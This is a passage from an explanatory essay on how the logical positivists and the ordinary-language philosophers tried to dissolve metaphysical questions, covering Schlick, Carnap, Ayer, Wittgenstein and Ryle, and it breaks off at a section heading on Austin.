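# The decline of verificationist and ordinary-language dissolutions in twentieth-century philosophy

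## What it means to dissolve a philosophical question

Metaphysics is the part of philosophy concerned with what exists and what it is like in the most general terms, beyond what any particular science tests. Metaphysical questions include whether people have free will and how the mind relates to the body. Philosophers tried to answer such questions for most of the subject's history, but between about 1925 and 1965 two movements argued that many of them were not genuine questions. The logical positivists, whose first centre was Vienna, held that metaphysical sentences have no testable content. The ordinary-language philosophers, who were strongest at Oxford, held that the problems come from misusing everyday words.

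Both movements had lost most of their influence by the early 1970s. Timothy Williamson, in *How Did We Get Here from There?* (2014), describes what followed as a flourishing of boldly speculative metaphysics, within the same tradition that had tried to abolish it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, still argue that certain philosophical questions are confused, in their case questions about the goals and agency of machines.

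### Answering, giving up and dissolving

To dissolve a question is to show that it rests on a confusion, so that nothing is left to answer. A well-known example comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a 1907 lecture by the American philosopher and psychologist William James. James came back from a walk to find his camping party arguing about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man on the far side walks round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. Everyone could accept that the man goes round the tree, but the party was evenly split over whether he also goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote.

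William James sided with neither party in a dispute over whether a man circling a tree goes round a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because its belly faces him the whole time. Everyone already agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they separated the two meanings, they could only disagree about how to use the verb "go round".

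Some questions involve no confusion even though no answer is available. Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna positivists, gave several examples in *Unanswerable Questions* (1935), including what Plato was doing at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday and how much Homer weighed when he began the *Iliad*. Nobody can now find out, but we know how someone could have, for instance by weighing Homer. Schlick called this an empirical impossibility, meaning that only circumstances prevent us from finding out. He also asked whether a small fish-shaped piece of silver lies on the far side of the moon, and was sure that nobody would ever travel round the moon to look. Astronauts did so in 1968, but their trip did not change what the question meant.

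Schlick contrasted these cases with "How much does philosophy weigh?", which nobody would try to answer, and, more provocatively, with "What is the nature of time?" He argued that explaining what a question means always comes down to describing how one would look for the answer. If nobody can describe such a search, the string of words is "no question at all". On this view, every real question has an answer that someone could find in principle.

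That conclusion rules out a position that many earlier philosophers held. Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, thought that questions about things as they are in themselves are genuine but that the human mind cannot answer them. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the book that made positivism famous in Britain, A. J. Ayer stressed that he wanted to base the impossibility of metaphysics on logic rather than, as Kant had, on a fact about human minds.

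Ayer had a good reason to call metaphysical sentences meaningless instead of false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a philosopher who denies that there are first causes or unchanging things is already making a metaphysical claim. Ayer knew the point from the British idealist F. H. Bradley, who had remarked that anyone ready to prove metaphysics impossible is a fellow metaphysician with a rival theory. Ayer hoped to stay out of the argument altogether.

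The squirrel question differs from the question about the nature of time because it has two clear meanings and an answer for each. James could state both meanings and let the campers check them. Schlick objected that the question about time has no meaning until somebody supplies one. This is much harder to establish, because the critic has to show that no acceptable explanation is available. A question can also rest on a false assumption, as when someone asks for the weight of philosophy. Stephen Maitzen, in *What does it mean to dissolve questions/problems* (2013), defines dissolving in general as challenging the often unnoticed assumptions that give rise to a problem.

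The more heated campers accused James of dodging and said that they meant plain English "round". David Chalmers gives a reason to take them seriously in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Suppose that English has only one relevant meaning for "go round", and that both sides intend to use the phrase as other English speakers do. Then one side is right and the other is wrong. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal. On his definition, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises *wholly* because of that disagreement. If the parties also disagree about the world, they will still have something to argue about after they agree on what the expression means.

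Chalmers's account also limits this tool in two ways. First, the word itself sometimes matters, as when a court has to decide whether a killing was murder and cannot simply distinguish two senses. Second, a dispute over the same sentence can be empty in one setting and factual in another. If the campers had agreed that the man went round some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, they could have settled the matter by looking. A critic therefore has to find out what the disputants already agree on, and cannot diagnose the dispute from its wording alone. GreaterWrong's *Dissolving the Question*, a page from an online community that discusses reasoning and AI, sets a stricter standard, which is that a dissolution must satisfy all the curiosity behind the question.

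### Meaning, truth and knowledge

The positivists' case depended on the principle that a sentence that is not true or false by definition has factual meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. Ayer illustrated this with a newly discovered painting attributed to Goya. Experts compare it with Goya's accepted works, look for signs of forgery and search old records. They may never agree, but each knows what evidence would count. If the same experts took up philosophy, some might maintain that the picture is a set of ideas in a mind, and others that it is objectively real. Ayer could think of no experience that would favour either side, and he concluded that the dispute, taken as metaphysics, was fictitious. He allowed that a logical question remained about how to analyse statements that something exists.

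Some sentences need no support from observation. "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic, which means that its meaning alone makes it true. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth depends partly on how much money pediatricians have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives both examples, along with a test that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. Replacing "pediatricians" with its definition turns the first sentence into "Doctors who specialize in children are doctors", whose form guarantees its truth, just as the form of "Cats that chase mice are cats" does. No definition can turn "Pediatricians are rich" into a sentence whose form guarantees its truth.

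A priori knowledge requires no experience beyond what it takes to learn the language. A person can know a priori that seven plus five equals twelve, but to know that it is raining she has to look outside or ask someone who has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* warns against confusing this distinction with the analytic-synthetic distinction. "Analytic" describes what makes a sentence true, while "a priori" describes how someone can know it.

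Kant thought that people can know some synthetic truths by thought alone. His example was that seven plus five equals twelve, which he held to be synthetic because the idea of twelve is not contained in the ideas of seven, five and addition. If thought alone can yield synthetic knowledge in arithmetic, perhaps it can do so in metaphysics as well. The positivists denied that there is any such synthetic a priori knowledge. They classed mathematics as analytic, and they pointed out that Einstein's theory of relativity had shown Euclidean geometry, one of the standard examples of synthetic a priori knowledge, to be false of physical space. They concluded that every meaningful sentence is either analytic, and so gives no information about the world, or open to some test by experience, which excludes any claim to describe the world by pure thought.

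Much depends on that division being complete. Most people would accept, without an experiment, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. The definition of "red" doesn't mention green, so the sentence does not look analytic. Taken at face value, the example is a reason to doubt that the positivists' two classes cover everything.

### The two movements

The Vienna Circle was a discussion group of philosophers with scientific training and scientists with philosophical interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, it met around Schlick, often weekly in term, from 1924 to 1936. In 1929 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the mathematician Hans Hahn and the social scientist Otto Neurath signed its public manifesto, *The Scientific Conception of the World*. They declared that their outlook "knows no unsolvable riddle". They would unmask some traditional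 problems as pseudo-problems and turn others into empirical problems for science. If someone asserted that there is a God, they proposed to ask what he meant instead of telling him he was wrong. They thought metaphysicians express a feeling about life, for which poetry or music would be a better medium. They also named James as an ally, "in a certain sense".

Ordinary-language philosophy began at Cambridge, after the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein returned there in 1929, and was strongest at Oxford from 1945 to the mid-1960s. Its main Oxford figures were Gilbert Ryle, J. L. Austin and P. F. Strawson. They too wanted to dissolve problems, but they disagreed with the positivists about where the problems come from. Carnap and his colleagues blamed everyday language, which has nouns for apples but also for hardness, friendship and sleep, and so makes it easy for philosophers to mistake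 qualities, relations and processes for things. The positivists' remedy was a purified symbolic language.

The Oxford philosophers thought that everyday language was in good order and that philosophers caused confusion by departing from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* gives the example of "empty space". Physicists use the phrase for a vacuum, while other people use it for a room without furniture or a field without buildings. Both uses are legitimate, but confusion starts when someone treats the physicist's use as the true meaning and concludes that no room has ever been empty.

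Philosophers in both movements disagreed among themselves. The manifesto was dedicated to Schlick, but he was critical of it. He saw philosophy as clarifying what people already mean, in science and in everyday speech. Carnap preferred to design new formal languages, and Neurath did not think philosophy was a separate discipline. They also argued for years over how to state the verification principle, their test of factual meaning. "Ordinary-language philosophy" was originally its opponents' term of derision, and its supposed members had no common programme. Wittgenstein denied that he had a theory and thought philosophy only reminds people of what they already know, whereas Strawson believed that studying concepts could produce new knowledge.

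Wittgenstein links the histories of verificationism and ordinary-language philosophy. His *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) was a main source for the Vienna Circle, and his later teaching inspired the reaction against the Circle.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1929 | Carnap, Hahn and Neurath publish the manifesto; Wittgenstein returns to Cambridge |
| 1936 | Ayer publishes *Language, Truth and Logic*; a former student murders Schlick in Vienna |
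| 1938 | The remnant of the Circle stops meeting; most leading members have left Austria |
| About 1945 | Oxford becomes the centre of ordinary-language philosophy |
| 1949 | Ryle publishes *The Concept of Mind* |
| 1951 | The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacks the analytic/synthetic distinction |
| 1953 | Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* appears, two years after his death |
| 1956–57 | Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" sets out the Oxford method |
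| 1959 | Strawson publishes *Individuals*, with the subtitle *An Essay in Descriptive Metaphysics* |
| 1960 | Austin dies |
| 1967 | Paul Grice, an Oxford critic of arguments from ordinary usage, leaves for Berkeley |
| 1972 | The American philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* appears in print |

### Why the dismissals failed

Philosophers may have abandoned these programmes for several reasons, which have different implications. One possibility is that the dismissed problems were real. If so, someone should since have made progress on at least a few of them, ideally with a result that even those who dismissed the problems would have had to accept.

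Alternatively, the arguments for dismissing the problems may have been bad. A reader can check this by examining the arguments, regardless of what happened later. But finding a fault would not show that the problems were genuine, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, Chalmers thinks one might well question both of James's definitions of "going round" in the squirrel case, but he still regards the dispute as verbal.

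Or fashion may have changed, so that a new generation stopped discussing the old arguments without answering them. Williamson, who arrived at Oxford as a student in 1973, recalls that younger philosophers found Ayer, and to a lesser extent Strawson, old-fashioned. He puts this down largely to how little modern formal logic either man knew. Their reaction could reflect a change of taste, or an improvement in method if the new logic exposed mistakes that the older philosophers could not see.

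The verdict need not be the same for every problem. The manifesto predicted that some problems would disappear and others would become scientific. When a question it had set aside comes back as an experiment, this may therefore be the result it was meant to achieve. The question's return counts against the manifesto only if the manifesto had declared that very question, in that sense, to be meaningless.

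## The verificationist case against metaphysics

The logical positivists based their rejection of metaphysics on an account of what it takes to understand a sentence. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), Schlick imagined a friend asking to visit a country where the sky is three times as blue as it is over England. He said he would not know how to grant this request, although every word in it is familiar, because English has no rule for combining a number with a colour in this way. The request would make sense if the friend supplied a rule, perhaps by choosing some measurable feature of a clear sky.

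### Meaning and verification

Schlick thought that people can explain words by means of other words only up to a point. Eventually somebody has to point to a blue object and say "blue", or show how to use a word such as "because" in a range of situations. He concluded that every meaningful sentence leads back, through the definitions of its words, to something a person could experience. To know what the sentence means is to know which experiences would show it to be true or false. Schlick's slogan was "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He refused to call this a theory because he thought it merely described how people already give meaning to their sentences in daily life and in physics. His best-known example was Einstein's treatment of simultaneity.

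A critic might accept the point about words but resist the conclusion about sentences. Someone who has learned "exist", "nobody" and "notice" from ordinary cases can combine them to describe a thing that exists although nobody could ever notice it. Schlick would answer that a word has a settled use only where speakers have rules for it, so a familiar word in a new combination may have no use, as with the blue sky. The argument depends on whether every untestable combination lacks a use in this way.

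Schlick required only that it be possible to test a claim, as with a claim about a piece of silver on the far side of the moon. "Positivism and Realism", his essay from the early 1930s reprinted in *Logical Positivism* (Ayer 1959), uses a lunar mountain 3,000 metres high to make the same point. Schlick held that the claim that the mountain exists would still be meaningful even if science proved that nobody would ever reach it. Ayer used a similar example and called such claims verifiable in principle, though not in practice.

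By 1936 Schlick held that the laws of nature have no bearing on whether a sentence is meaningful. "Rivers flow uphill" is false but meaningful, and a sentence can have meaning even if the test a speaker lays down for it would require light to travel faster than it does. He thought only logical impossibility makes a sentence meaningless, and that it arises when speakers break their own rules for using words, as when someone says a child is naked but wearing a long white nightgown.

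The lunar mountain differs from another of Schlick's examples, a nucleus inside every electron that never has any effect on anything. Someone who proposes such a nucleus has to admit that everything would be the same without it, so Schlick concluded that this person has told us nothing.

Some claims unexpectedly pass this test. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had called the hypothesis of immortality unverifiable. Schlick disagreed. He could easily imagine watching his own funeral, so he classed survival after death as an empirical hypothesis, with "Wait until you die!" as the method of verifying it.

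Other questions also fail the test, such as whether a color looks the same to different people, which many people have wondered about without reading any philosophy. Two people may look at a piece of green paper and both describe it as yellower than the carpet and bluer than a billiard cloth, yet one might have the experience that the other has when looking at something red. If such differences were systematic, nothing either of them said would reveal them. Schlick held that "they have the same experience" can only mean that their reactions agree. He thought it meaningless to ask further whether the two experiences are alike in quality, and he acknowledged that most people find this very hard to accept.

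### Words without criteria

Carnap (1932), in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, applied the same view of meaning to the vocabulary and grammar of metaphysics. He used "meaningless" in a strict sense. It is pointless to ask for the average weight of the Viennese whose telephone numbers end in 3, false that Vienna had six inhabitants in 1910, and contradictory that two people are each a year older than the other. Carnap counted all these sentences as meaningful, because only a meaningful sentence can be pointless or false. A pseudo-statement looks like a statement but has no meaning, either because it contains a meaningless word or because it combines meaningful words in a way that makes no sense.

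Carnap held that a word has meaning only if there is a criterion for applying it. For example, "This thing is an arthropod" is equivalent to "This thing is an animal with a segmented body and jointed legs." Further definitions connect the words in this second statement to the words in observation statements.

Suppose that someone invents the word "babig" ("teavy" in the English translation) and says that some things are babig and others are not. When we ask how to tell them apart, he answers that babig things have no observable signs and that finite minds will never know which things they are. Carnap would not accept the word as meaningful. The speaker may protest that he means something by it, but this shows only that he associates the word with certain images and feelings.

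In the German original, *Überwindung der Metaphysik durch logische Analyse der Sprache*, Carnap added a second invented word, "bebig", which does have a criterion. A thing is bebig if and only if it is four-sided. Speakers might say they mean a hidden property, of which the four sides are only the visible sign. Carnap replied that once the criterion is fixed, the word means "four-sided" and nobody is free to mean anything more by it. This is less obviously right than his verdict on "babig", because doctors named many diseases after their symptoms while believing, correctly, that the disease was the hidden cause of those symptoms. Carnap could answer that a hidden cause has other effects through which someone might detect it, and that his imagined speakers can point to none.

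Carnap thought that metaphysicians use "principle" as emptily as his imagined speaker used "babig", an invented word with no test for applying it. They have named such things as water, number, spirit and the unconscious as the principle of the world. When asked what this means, they say that the world arises out of it. Ordinarily one thing arises out of another when things of the first kind regularly follow things of the second, which anybody can check. Metaphysicians say they don't mean this, since their thesis would then belong to physics, but they offer no other test. Carnap concluded that the word had lost its old meaning without gaining a new one, and that it seemed significant only because of associations left over from its earlier use.

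### Sentences that break logical syntax

"Caesar is and" is ungrammatical. "Caesar is a prime number" has the same grammar as "Caesar is a general", but Carnap considered it as senseless as "Caesar is and", because only a number can be either prime or not prime. He hoped that logicians would build a language with a grammar fine enough to exclude such sentences. If he was right about metaphysics, nobody could express it in that language.

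Carnap's main example came from *What Is Metaphysics?* (1929) by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger says that we are to investigate beings and "nothing else", then asks about this Nothing, and finally states that "the Nothing itself nothings". Carnap compared such sentences with sentences about rain.

| About rain | About nothing | In a logically correct language |
|---|---|---|
| Rain is outside | Nothing is outside | There does not exist anything that is outside |
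| We know the rain | We know the Nothing | No such sentence |
| The rain rains | The Nothing nothings | No such sentence |

Both English sentences in the top row make sense, but only "rain" refers to something. "Nothing is outside" denies that there is any *x* such that *x* is outside, which a logician can write as ¬∃*x* Outside(*x*). No part of the formula stands for an object called Nothing. In English, however, "nothing" appears where a noun would, which tempts people to ask what Nothing is like and how we know it. "The Nothing nothings" is also defective because the verb "to nothing" never had a meaning.

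Carnap considered a more charitable reading, on which Heidegger uses "nothing" for an emotional state such as anxiety. He rejected it because Heidegger uses the word in its normal logical sense in the phrase "nothing else" and then immediately asks about "this Nothing". Carnap also pointed out that Heidegger admits his questions conflict with logic. Carnap thought this settled the matter, but Heidegger concluded that logic has no sovereignty in philosophy. Carnap's argument can therefore persuade only readers who think that philosophers must obey logic.

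Carnap and Ayer found a related mistake in talk about existence. Because "Martyrs exist" looks like "Martyrs suffer", a philosopher may suppose that existence is an attribute of martyrs and start to speculate about their Being. In *The Elimination Of Metaphysics*, the first chapter of *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer replied with Kant's point that when we ascribe an attribute to a thing, we already assume that it exists. If existence were an attribute, "Martyrs exist" would be true automatically and "Martyrs do not exist" would contradict itself, and neither is the case.

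Carnap also accused Descartes of bad logic in "I think, therefore I am". In modern logic the sign for existence attaches to predicates and never to names, so Carnap held that "I am" is ill-formed and that "I think" implies only that something thinks. But the same logic has a sign for identity, so it can express "Descartes exists" as "something is identical with Descartes". Carnap was therefore too quick to call "I am" senseless.

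Carnap's diagnosis of "nothing" relies only on the logic of "there is", so a philosopher can accept it without believing that meaning is a matter of verification. For the same reason, it applies only to sentences that contain this kind of logical mistake, and "Every event has a cause" does not. To dismiss metaphysics as a whole, Carnap needed a more general argument.

### From particular sentences to all metaphysics

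That argument relies on the positivists' view that every meaningful sentence is either analytic or testable by experience. Carnap added contradictions as a third class. To use Ayer's example, the analytic sentence that lions either are or are not carnivorous tells us nothing about lions. Sentences that experience can test belong to science. Carnap took metaphysics to aim at knowledge that science cannot reach, so the classification leaves no kind of statement for a metaphysician to make. The argument is valid, so an opponent has to find a meaningful statement outside the classification. Carnap later noted that he did not object to attempts to combine the results of the sciences into a general picture.

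Carnap held that even an omniscient being could not answer metaphysical questions, because they are not real questions. He agreed that a being with greater powers than ours could teach us a great deal. It might prove Fermat's theorem or discover a law of nature, and we could test what it told us, just as a blind person can test the whole of physics. But if it told us something we had no way of testing, we would hear only sounds.

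To explain why so many intelligent people had devoted themselves to metaphysics, Carnap kept to the manifesto's view that they were expressing a feeling about life. He added that they deceived themselves by giving this feeling the form of a theory, with premises, conclusions and refutations of their rivals. He called them "musicians without musical ability". He made a partial exception of Friedrich Nietzsche, who had openly chosen a poetic form for *Thus Spake Zarathustra*. Ayer rejected the comparison with poets. He pointed out that most lines of poetry have a literal meaning, and that a poet who writes nonsense does so on purpose, whereas a metaphysician does so by mistake, misled by grammar or faulty reasoning.

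Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, points out that the positivists' principle concerned only cognitive meaning, which is whatever determines whether a sentence is true or false. Cognitive meaning excludes the feelings a sentence expresses and its personal or cultural associations. Critics have often missed this restriction and supposed that the positivists denied metaphysical sentences any kind of meaning. When Carnap called metaphysical statements meaningless in the strictest sense, he meant that they could be neither true nor false, and in the same essay he granted that they have another kind of content. Uebel allows that the early positivists seldom wrote "cognitive" and may have regarded everything else as a subject for psychology. The correction removes an absurdity from the positivists' position, but on their view a metaphysical doctrine with only emotional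 meaning still cannot be true.

### God, the Absolute and moral judgement

Under Ayer's test, a sentence has factual meaning for someone only if that person knows which observations would lead him to accept or reject it. He took an example from Bradley, for whom the Absolute was reality as a single whole: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would show whether the Absolute enters into evolution. He granted that Bradley might be using English words in an unusual way, but held that the sentence communicated nothing until somebody explained how to verify it. He said the same of the dispute between monists, who hold that reality is one substance, and pluralists, who hold that it is many.

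For Carnap, whether statements about God are meaningful depends on how the speaker uses the word. In mythology, gods live on Olympus or show themselves in visible events, so statements about them are meaningful. A theologian who speaks of God in this way has to accept the judgement of science. If he means a being beyond all experience, he needs a new criterion for the word, and Carnap found none. Ayer concluded that if "God exists" has no factual meaning, then neither does "God does not exist", which was unwelcome to unbelievers as well. On his view, the agnostic is also wrong to treat the question as open.

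Moral judgements were a harder case for the positivists, because hardly anyone wants to give them up. Ayer's sixth chapter, "Critique of Ethics and Theology", begins with the objection that statements of value are genuine statements about the world, although they do not predict any experience. If that were so, his two classes would not cover every meaningful statement. Carnap had already argued that if "good" has an empirical criterion, a sentence containing it is an ordinary factual statement and expresses no value judgement, and that otherwise the sentence is a pseudo-statement.

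Ayer's solution is known as emotivism. According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than someone who says "You stole that money." The word "wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror or special exclamation marks would. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had distinguished emotive from fact-stating uses of language in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923) and suggested a similar account of "good".

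A survey in the Gifford Lectures distinguishes Ayer's view from the view that moral judgements describe feelings. David Hume took a moral judgement to be a report of how people generally feel, and Edvard Westermarck took it to be a report of how the speaker feels. A report is true or false, but on Ayer's view the speaker expresses a feeling without reporting it, so the judgement is neither. When two people argue about whether a theft was wrong, they can still disagree about what happened, why the thief did it and what harm it caused. If they agree on all this and one still condemns the theft while the other does not, they differ in attitude, and no further fact could show either to be mistaken.

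Ayer's emotivism aroused even more controversy than his book's dismissal of metaphysics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Philosophers later doubted the pure form of emotivism, and the Gifford Lectures' *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* cites its conflict with ordinary meaning as one cause. People normally say that moral judgements are judgements, and that some of them are true. Ayer acknowledged this conflict but kept his view.

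### Several principles under one name

Schlick, Carnap and Ayer did not all defend the same principle. Uebel lists six ways in which versions of it differed. He considers the most important to be whether a version gave an account of what a sentence means or only a test of whether it has factual meaning at all. Wittgenstein offered an account of meaning in conversations with Schlick and the Circle member Friedrich Waismann in December 1929 and January 1930. Carnap had proposed the more modest test in 1928. On Wittgenstein's account, one would have to specify everything that would establish the truth of "Arsenic is poisonous" to say what it means, whereas one could show that it passes Carnap's test just by describing an experience that would support it or count against it. Uebel thinks that the positivists themselves often failed to distinguish the two.

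They also disagreed about how conclusive a test must be. No finite number of poisonings can prove that arsenic is always poisonous. Wittgenstein demanded complete verification, which meant that scientific laws were not statements. Schlick accepted this and described laws as instructions for forming statements. From about 1931 Carnap and others rejected the requirement, since a principle meant to protect science from metaphysics should not exclude the laws of physics.

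Ayer sided with the liberals and required only that some observation be relevant to a statement. More exactly, a statement is factual if, together with other premises, it implies some observation statement that those premises alone do not. He later had to correct this formula. He also denied that a factual statement must be conclusively refutable, because someone can always rescue a hypothesis by supposing that the circumstances of the observation were not what they seemed.

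Schlick and Carnap also differed over what makes a test possible, though they agreed that nobody need have carried it out. Schlick required only that someone could describe the test without contradiction, whereas Carnap required that the laws of nature allow it. An objection to the principle may therefore defeat one version but not another.

### Why the argument persuaded people

Schlick began "The Turning Point in Philosophy" (1930) with philosophers' failure to agree on anything. Descartes, Spinoza and Kant each believed that he had finally found the right method, and each new system started again from the beginning. Verificationism offered the explanation that nobody had won these disputes because no possible observation favoured either side. Schlick expected some philosophers to carry on with the old questions for centuries, like actors who have not noticed that the audience is leaving.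 The same record would be unsurprising if the questions were genuine and very difficult, so the lack of progress alone cannot show that they were meaningless, though it did make people willing to listen to an argument that they were.

Verificationists contrasted metaphysics with physics. Schlick believed that a science separates from philosophy when its basic concepts become clear enough for research to proceed, and that great scientific advances clarify such concepts further. Philosophers could thus hope to contribute to physics, the most successful inquiry of the age, by analysing what its statements mean.

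The positivists relied on the new logic of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, which could show the difference between "Rain is outside" and "Nothing is outside" that grammar conceals. It also gave them a reason to class mathematics as analytic, since Russell and A. N. Whitehead had tried to show that mathematics reduces to logic.

Some members of the Circle also had political aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they linked the attack on metaphysics to a public defence of Enlightenment reason as irrationalism and antisemitism grew in Austria. In November 1928 they helped to found the Ernst Mach Association, which Austrian freethinkers had first proposed. The association, named after the Viennese physicist and philosopher, organised popular lectures on scientific ways of thinking. Schlick became its president, Hahn a vice-president, and Neurath and Carnap joined its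 secretariat.

These circumstances help explain the combative tone of the best-known texts. Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, regards both the manifesto and the essay on eliminating metaphysics as untypical of Carnap, who generally preferred technical work and entered controversies mainly when his friends urged him to. Neurath had taken part in the revolutionary government in Munich after the First World War, but Ayer recalled that the other members had not been conspicuously active in politics. But their critical and scientific outlook was enough to make Austria's right-wing clerical governments suspicious of them. The association had to close early in 1934, and after Schlick's murder two years later, obituaries in the government press came close to suggesting that logical positivists deserved to be murdered.

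## The ordinary-language case against philosophical problems

Ordinary-language philosophers usually examined a philosophical claim by asking how people use its main words outside philosophy, rather than whether any observation could confirm it. They then asked whether the philosopher who made the claim was still using the words in that way. If he was not, they thought he should explain the new use, and they expected many problems to disappear when he tried.

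### Wittgenstein on use and therapy

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein had looked for a rigid logical structure within language. During the 1930s he gave this up and began to describe how people actually speak. In an early example in *Philosophical Investigations*, someone hands a shopkeeper a slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds the colour next to the word "red" on a chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. Wittgenstein said that the question of what the word "five" stands for does not arise here, because we have already seen how the shopkeeper uses it. He identified a word's meaning with its use in a large class of cases, though not in all.

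This removes one motive for metaphysics. If every noun has to stand for something, a philosopher who finds no visible object for "five" or "mind" will look for an invisible one. Austin made a similar point about universals, entities such as greyness that all grey things supposedly share, in a 1939 paper reprinted in *Philosophical Papers* (1961). One argument for universals is that people call many different things "grey", so there must be a single thing that the word names. Austin asked why a word should not apply to many things.

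Talk about sensations was one of Wittgenstein's main examples of how language misleads people. Avramides, in *Wittgenstein and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, cites his discussion of the remark that I know what I mean by "toothache" but nobody else can. Having a toothache really is different from watching someone else have one, and people take this difference to show that each person's pain is an object that others can never reach. Wittgenstein objected that they had misdescribed the use of "toothache". Parents teach the word to children who are holding their jaws and crying, and dentists often know perfectly well which of their patients are in pain. In what became known as the private language argument, he went on to argue that a language only its speaker could understand would have no standard of correctness.

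Wittgenstein compared philosophical methods to therapies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* lists several methods that Malcolm, his American pupil, adopted from him. A philosopher using them describes the circumstances in which people use a word such as "certainty", compares this with simpler uses in imaginary communities, and tries to find out what tempted someone to use the word misleadingly. The aim is to "bring words back from their metaphysical to their everyday use". Wittgenstein thought that philosophy should leave the use of language as it is.

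On this approach, the person with the problem has to recognise the diagnosis as correct. This makes a successful treatment more convincing than a ruling that a sentence is meaningless, but it also means that the treatment can fail. If someone agrees with everything Wittgenstein says about how people use "toothache" and still wonders about other people's pains, then either the treatment is incomplete or the question did not come from a misuse of words. Wittgenstein offered no general way to decide between these explanations.

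### Ryle's category mistake

The best-known dissolution of a traditional problem came from Gilbert Ryle at Oxford. He held the university's chair of metaphysical philosophy from 1945 and edited the journal *Mind* from 1947, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked a doctrine that he traced mainly to Descartes. It holds that a person has a body, which is in space and observable by anyone, and a mind, which is not in space and is observable only by its owner. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" in the book's opening chapter, *Descartes' myth*.

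The doctrine leads to two familiar problems. It is hard to see how a decision that is nowhere in space could move a leg, or how anyone could know that other people have minds if he only ever observes their bodies. Ryle rejected the doctrine instead of trying to solve these problems within it. He argued that it rests on a category mistake, which means treating a thing as if it belonged to the wrong logical type.

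His first example is a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes that the university is another institution of the same kind. His guide has to explain that the university is the way everything he has seen is organised, so he has already seen it. Similarly, someone watching cricket for the first time might identify the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and then ask whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not an additional job.

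These newcomers have not yet learned the words "university" and "team spirit". Ryle was more interested in people who use a word competently in daily life and go wrong only when they theorise. John Doe may talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer in some discussions but be unable to explain why he never meets him in the street. As long as he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will imagine an elusive, bodiless man, "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere".

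Ryle thought that Descartes had made this sort of mistake in response to Galileo, whose mechanics promised to explain the movements of everything in space. Descartes accepted the mechanics as a scientist, but his religion kept him from accepting that people are merely complicated clockwork. He saw that words for intelligence and choice do not describe mechanical processes, and inferred that they must describe non-mechanical ones. The mind became a second machine inside the body, and Descartes could describe it only in negatives, as something that was not in space, did not move, and was not open to public view.

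In later chapters Ryle proposed that most words about the mind describe how people act and what they are disposed to do. A clown who trips on purpose, for example, shows his cleverness in the way he trips, without a separate act of clever thinking beforehand. If every clever act required an earlier clever thought, that thought would require another before it, and nobody could begin. Many readers took Ryle's account for a form of behaviourism, which most philosophers of mind later rejected.

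Ryle accepted that there are mental processes, such as doing long division and making a joke, but denied that they can be counted alongside physical processes. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Ryle thought it equally absurd to say that there are both bodies and minds. Materialists, who say that only bodies exist, and idealists, who say that only minds do, suppose that one must choose between the two. Ryle concluded that their theories are both "answers to an improper question".

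The stories about the university and the gloves illustrate this conclusion but do not prove it. Once the guide has explained the word "university", the visitor has no reason to think anything is missing from his tour. A follower of Descartes, however, thinks a full description of how people behave does leave something out, such as what a toothache feels like. Ryle acknowledged that he still had to prove his charge and promised to do so by deriving absurd consequences from the doctrine.

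Teachers, critics and biographers constantly describe other people as hopeful, amused or determined, and they correct these descriptions when they turn out to be wrong. If these words referred to events that only one person could observe, nobody could tell whether he was applying them correctly to anyone else. Ryle pointed out that philosophers had constructed their theories of mind because people use such words successfully, and that the official theory made this success impossible. His argument is powerful against the view that the mind is wholly hidden from others, but weaker against the view that mental events are inner causes that behaviour usually reveals, since people often succeed in talking about hidden causes through their effects.

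One can also fairly ask whether anyone believed the whole doctrine that Ryle attacked. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, replies that Ryle was attacking errors just below the surface of people's thinking. Everyone can laugh at such errors once they are pointed out, but few people escape their influence.

### Austin on the argument from illusion

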